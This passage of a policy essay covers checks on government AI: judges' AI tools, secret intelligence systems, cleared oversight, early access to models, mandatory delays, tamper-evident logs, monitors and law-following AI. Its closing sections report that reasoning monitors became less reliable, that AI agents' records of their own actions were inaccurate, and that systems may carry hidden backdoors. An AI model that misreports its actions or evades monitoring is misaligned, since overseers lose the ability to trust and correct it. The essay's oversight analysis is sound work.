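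A simple calculation supports them. Suppose a tool misses a decisive precedent in 5% of cases, and judges always follow it. If the trial judge and the three appeal judges use the same tool, the appeal corrects none of these mistakes. If all four use tools whose mistakes are independent, at least two of the three appeal judges miss the precedent in about 0.7% of cases. The trial judge and the appeal court then both miss it in fewer than 4 cases in 10,000. Real tools share some of their mistakes, so the true figure would be between these extremes.

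Judges who choose their own tools could also become less dependent on the government. A judge with 3,700 documents and two law clerks has to rely heavily on the parties to tell her what matters. With a good model, she could search the documents herself and find an email that neither side mentioned. If she used a different model from the agency's, she would also have a better chance of noticing mistakes the agency's model made. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has used AI for a second opinion on the ordinary meaning of words in statutes, according to Schneier and Sanders. Since *Loper Bright*, judges have had to answer more such questions without deferring to the agency.

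Schneier and Sanders point out, however, that a judge may have no duty to tell anyone that she consulted an AI. If she doesn't disclose it, the losing side can't challenge the AI's answer, much as a claimant can't challenge a hidden risk score. If a tool has given the judge a fact or an argument that affects the outcome, she should tell both sides before she rules and let them respond.

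## Checking AI use that is secret or very fast

When an intelligence agency uses AI to choose whom to watch, the people it chooses usually never find out, so they don't bring a case. Other AI-assisted decisions are public but take effect before anyone can object. Secrecy and speed often go together, but they need different remedies. A secret programme may run for years, which gives an overseer with security clearance time to examine it. An agency could announce a fast system months in advance and still leave no time to stop individual decisions.

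### The double black box

Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box" describes AI inside secret operations. As Rozenshtein explains it, the inner box is an AI system that even its designers can't fully explain, and the outer box is official secrecy, including the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of court. Deeks was deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council in 2021 and 2022, according to the Miller Center's *The Double Black Box*. Patel (2025), reviewing Deeks's book, thinks it amply demonstrates the problem.

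Secrecy and opacity are each easier to deal with alone. Outsiders can test an opaque system that is open to the public by sending it similar cases and comparing the answers. An auditor with a security clearance can read the rules of a simple secret system. When a system is both secret and opaque, few people are allowed to examine it, and they may not be able to tell what it is doing. Officials may not know either, so they can mislead an overseer without meaning to.

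The government has given a court false information about a system much simpler than today's AI. The National Security Agency used to collect records of Americans' phone calls with permission from the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The court let the agency search the records only for numbers with a reasonably suspected link to terrorism. But an automated alert system compared new records with a list of 17,835 numbers, and in January 2009 only 1,935 of them met that standard. The government had told the court for more than two years that all of them did. The agency later explained that nobody there had a complete technical understanding of the system.

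Judge Reggie Walton learned of the problem from Justice Department lawyers. He then made the agency ask the court's permission for each search, except when a life was in immediate danger. He didn't need to understand the software to do that, but even an expert could not have found the problem from the papers he had been given. The public heard about it in 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks.

### What cleared overseers can see

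US law requires the president to keep the intelligence committees of both chambers "fully and currently informed". For a covert action, the president must sign a written finding and normally tell the committees before it starts, although in extraordinary circumstances he can tell only eight congressional leaders. Committee members can read classified documents, question officials and attach secret conditions to funding. They don't routinely see an agency's AI systems, data or logs, and they may not know enough about a programme to ask for them. Fewer than one in ten members of Congress sit on these committees, so the rest have to trust them.

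Cleared staff do most of the detailed work, but the executive grants the clearances and sometimes excludes staff from a briefing. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few members of Congress told about a secret surveillance programme, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and couldn't evaluate the programme without consulting his staff. The committee already employed people who could have helped him, so hiring more would have made no difference.

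Staff may also have to work on the executive's computers. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly accessed files used by Senate staff investigating the agency's interrogation programme. If the only copy of a classified model runs on an agency's network, the agency could read the questions investigators ask the model.

The surveillance court usually hears only from the government. Since 2015 its judges have normally had to appoint an outside adviser when a case raises a new or significant legal question. The advisers hold clearances and can argue against the government, and some of them understand the technology. But they see only what the court and the government show them, and they can't inspect an agency. If an application doesn't mention that an AI system picked the target, the judge may not realise the case raises a new question. The court also has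 no authority over military targeting, cyberattacks, most spying abroad or personal data that agencies buy from brokers.

Britain gives its judges more support. A judge must approve most interception warrants that ministers sign, and the judges' office has a panel of technical advisers. It also has inspectors who visit the agencies to see how they used the warrants. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee is in a weaker position because it needs the prime minister's clearance to publish. Its report on Russian interference came out in July 2020, nine months after the committee sent it to him and several months after a general election.

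Outsiders can't fill many of these gaps. The public US inventory of AI uses leaves out defence and intelligence, and the White House budget office's rules for high-impact AI don't cover AI that is part of a national security system in any other department. Investigators may not be able to get records from the supplier either. Forethought points out that government contracts often require "zero data retention", which bars the company from keeping the agency's questions or the model's answers. This protects secrets from a breach at the company, but it means only the agency can have a copy, and it may not have made one.

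### Early access to new models

The executive may also learn what a new model can do before its overseers can try it. President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, told officials to design a voluntary scheme for the most advanced models. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order doesn't entitle the government to access, but it gives every role in the process to executive officials and mentions neither Congress nor the courts.

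Companies may not feel free to refuse. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The centre, a critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that the president is controlling releases in secret and without a law from Congress. It says he could secretly give his own party early access before an election and deny it to the other, though it offers no evidence that he has done so.

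Senators were still asking for the scheme's rules in October 2026, a much smaller request than asking for the models. Officials had finished the rules by early August but did not publish them. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even say that one took place (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In September the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, demanded a classified briefing on frontier AI testing for all senators (The Straits Times, *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*). In October two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced the rules (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). A week later it was still unclear who had access to the rules (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). A nonprofit group, the Protect Democracy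 Project, sued for documents and reached an agreement with the government, but a White House office then refused to hand over key ones (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

There is a reasonable case for some of this secrecy. A column in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the scheme's real use is to give the government a head start that could help with cyberattack and defence, and that the government would want to keep this private anyway. That is a good reason to keep test results from the public, and so from foreign governments, but not from intelligence committees that already handle such secrets.

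Making the scheme mandatory wouldn't fix this by itself. Two House members, one from each party, introduced a bill in November that would require developers to submit their most powerful models for review. But under the system described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would get the access and make the recommendations. Overseers also have less public testing to rely on. The small Commerce Department centre that tests AI models has stopped publishing its research, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026).

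Neither Congress nor the courts appear to have equivalent early access to the models. Congress could get most of the benefit by requiring the NSA to share its test results with cleared committee staff and GAO auditors as soon as it has them, and to let those staff try the models on the same secure computers. Courts need early access less because they review decisions after the executive has made them, but the surveillance court's technical advisers could use the test results. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised oversight of AI companies.

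### When a hearing comes too late

Courts can move quickly. On a Saturday evening in March 2025, a federal judge, James Boasberg, told government lawyers to turn round planes that were taking Venezuelan men to a prison in El Salvador. The planes flew on, and the government later argued that his spoken order had not been binding. Five weeks later, the Supreme Court stopped the removal of another group with an order issued at about one in the morning. In both cases, lawyers had heard of the plans a few hours ahead. If an AI system approved removals and booked seats as planes became available, lawyers might not hear of a removal until the plane had landed.

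Military systems can be faster still. In a scenario Rozenshtein imagines, a counterattack on a foreign network is over within three minutes. US law already requires the Defense Department to notify the defence committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation, but notice given after an operation has ended can only affect later ones.

In his scenario, the system acts under "pre-delegated protocols", which means that commanders decided beforehand what it could do and when. They probably spent weeks on that decision, and those weeks may be a better time for a committee to check it.

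### Approving kinds of action in advance

Overseers who can't review each action can still review the rules that permit it. Deeks has suggested treating the riskiest national security uses of AI somewhat like covert action, with approval by the president and notice to Congress. An approval for a cyber defence system might let it block traffic and disable an attacking server, but not interfere with a power grid or a hospital. It would also limit the damage the system may cause and set an expiry date.

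The surveillance court has tried something similar. Since 2008 it has reviewed the rules under which agencies collect foreigners' messages from US companies, instead of approving each target. In a 2022 ruling, the court described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of this data, including one batch that covered over 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Government lawyers had found the searches by checking logs. The FBI then changed its software so that staff had to opt in to searching this data and needed a lawyer's approval for large batches. Its searches for Americans fell by more than 90% in a year, although one very large batch had inflated the earlier figure. Approving the rules had not prevented the abuse, but it gave auditors a standard to check the logs against.

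The US has few such rules in law for AI in weapons. Forethought notes that only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons specifically, and the department could withdraw it at any time. Since December 2023, Congress has required the department to tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. No specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the military. Forethought suggests limits on how much autonomous force one person can command, on where weapons will work, and on what a commander can order without a second person's approval.

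Commanders can fairly object that nobody can foresee every attack, and that an enemy who learned an AI system's limits could stay just inside them. The government can show the exact limits to a committee while keeping them secret from the public. In Britain, a minister can issue an urgent interception warrant without a judge, but the warrant lapses unless a judge approves it within three working days. A similar rule could let a commander exceed an AI system's limits once without changing them permanently. US courts would be reluctant to approve military action in advance, so committees are the more realistic overseers of military action, while judges can approve surveillance and law enforcement.

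### Delaying what nobody can undo

Under a mandatory delay, an AI system can decide immediately, but the agency must wait before taking a step it can't reverse. An agency might have to give two weeks' notice before it deports someone, demolishes a house or ends home care for a person who can't live without it. Fines need no delay because the agency can refund one that turns out to be wrong.

Rough numbers can help a legislature decide whether to require a delay. If one order in 100 is unlawful and a two-week delay lets courts stop half of those, delaying 200 orders prevents one wrongful act on average. The delay is worthwhile if that act is more than 200 times as bad as a two-week wait. Sending someone to a foreign prison by mistake probably is. Delay is the wrong remedy for a system that shoots down incoming missiles, because even a one-minute wait could lead to the loss of a ship.

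Emergency exceptions can make a delay meaningless. US law normally makes the president wait 15 or 30 days after notifying Congress of a large arms sale. In May 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency over Iran and skipped the wait for 22 sales worth about $8 billion. Congress voted to block some of the sales, and Trump vetoed the resolutions. If AI makes emergencies almost continuous, as Rozenshtein expects, a president could skip nearly every delay. An exception would be harder to abuse if a judge had to confirm the emergency, or if the exception covered only the case at hand.

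### Logs and automatic reports

Most of these remedies depend on records. Forethought proposes requiring agencies to keep comprehensive logs of their AI use and making those logs federal records, which officials may not destroy without permission from the National Archives. A useful log would show the instructions given to the system, the data it consulted, the model version, each action it took, and who changed its permissions. Classified logs could stay on classified computers.

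An overseer also needs to know that nobody has edited the log. An agency could compute a short digital fingerprint of each day's log and send it to a court or committee. The fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the log's contents, but if anyone later changes the log, it will no longer match the fingerprint. The overseer can therefore check records years later without the agency first handing over any secrets. This method can't detect actions that the system never logged.

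A more ambitious option is for executive AI to report to overseers automatically. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss live updates to committees. The AI could also alert Congress to abuses by itself, and Forethought suggests alerting the surveillance court too. A government could object that such a feed would attract spies and that members of Congress might leak from it. O'Keefe and colleagues raise a less ambitious option, an AI auditor that inspects the executive's systems without revealing sensitive information. It might run inside an agency's network and report only that 12 searches lacked authorisation, without naming anyone. The committee would need to choose and test the auditor itself.

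False alarms are another practical problem. Suppose government AI systems take a million actions a day, 100 of which are unlawful. A monitor that catches 90% of the unlawful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would send about 10,100 alerts a day, only 90 of them real. If each reviewer could handle 50 alerts a day, the committee would need about 200 reviewers. With a false alarm rate of 0.01%, it would get about 190 alerts, nearly half of them real, and four reviewers would be enough. Congress should insist on testing the false alarm rate before it accepts any monitor. It should also have staff examine a random sample of actions that raised no alert, because officials who learn what triggers the monitor can avoid setting it off.

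### Systems that obey court orders and the law

An AI system could respond to a court order faster than a department does. If a judge suspended the benefits agency's new scoring model, for example, software could restore the previous version within minutes.

Automatic compliance is easiest when the order is simple and the system can confirm that a court issued it, but many orders are neither clear nor final. The government and the lawyers for the Venezuelan men disagreed about what Boasberg had ordered and whether it applied to planes outside US airspace. Courts may also issue conflicting orders, and a forged order could halt a public service. A more cautious design would pause the disputed action when a verified order arrives and request clarification from the court. An official could still override the pause, but only deliberately, and the judge could use the log to identify whom to hold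 in contempt.

Law-following AI would refuse illegal instructions even when no court has ruled on them. It could work at machine speed and inside a secret programme, where no judge or journalist is present, so it would be most useful where other checks are weakest. Forethought lists some unsettled questions, such as which laws the system should follow and how it should decide whether an action would probably break them.

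Someone also has to write the account of the law that the system follows. Inside the US executive, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel usually interprets the law, and other departments treat its opinions as binding. In August 2002 the office secretly advised that waterboarding would not break the US law against torture, but the government later disowned that advice. An AI system trained to follow the law as the office interpreted it would have helped to plan the interrogations. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the office needs reform to stop biased opinions from approving harmful uses of AI. If the system's supplier wrote the account of the law instead, a private company would decide what soldiers and police may do.

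It would be better for Congress to set the basic prohibitions and require the system to rank court rulings above the executive's own opinions. Cleared lawyers from outside the executive could then test the system on hundreds of invented orders, including some of a kind that courts have already held unlawful. Testing would also help answer another objection, that an enemy could exploit the rules. If a system always refuses to attack hospitals, for instance, an enemy might disguise a command post as one. Human soldiers face the same trick, and the laws of war already deal with it, but a system that applies a rule mechanically may be easier to fool.

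Training alone can't guarantee that a system will refuse unlawful instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how anyone could be sure that a system has no hidden "backdoors" that make it behave lawlessly under certain conditions. Limits outside the model are easier to inspect. For example, a system without access to a database of political donors can't search it, whatever anyone tells it to do.

### Whether AI's recorded reasoning can be trusted

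Forethought thinks AI is in principle much easier to audit than people. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and other AI systems can search those records for suspicious behaviour. An investigator who questions a human official a year later has to rely on the official's memory and honesty.

This advantage has become less certain. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitoring a model's recorded reasoning had become less reliable with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* describes an outside review of AI agents that OpenAI was testing, which found that the agents' records of their own actions were not always accurate.

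Records of a system's reasoning are still worth keeping. A sign of wrongdoing in them, such as a mention of getting round a court order, is a strong reason to investigate, but innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence that the action was lawful. The log of what the system did should come from separate software that the system can't alter, such as the database that received its search or the network that carried its command.

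Overseers can also measure how well the monitoring works. An audit office could give a copy of the system some forbidden tasks in a sealed test environment and count how many the monitor catches. It would have to repeat the test for every new model, because a result for one version may not hold for the next.
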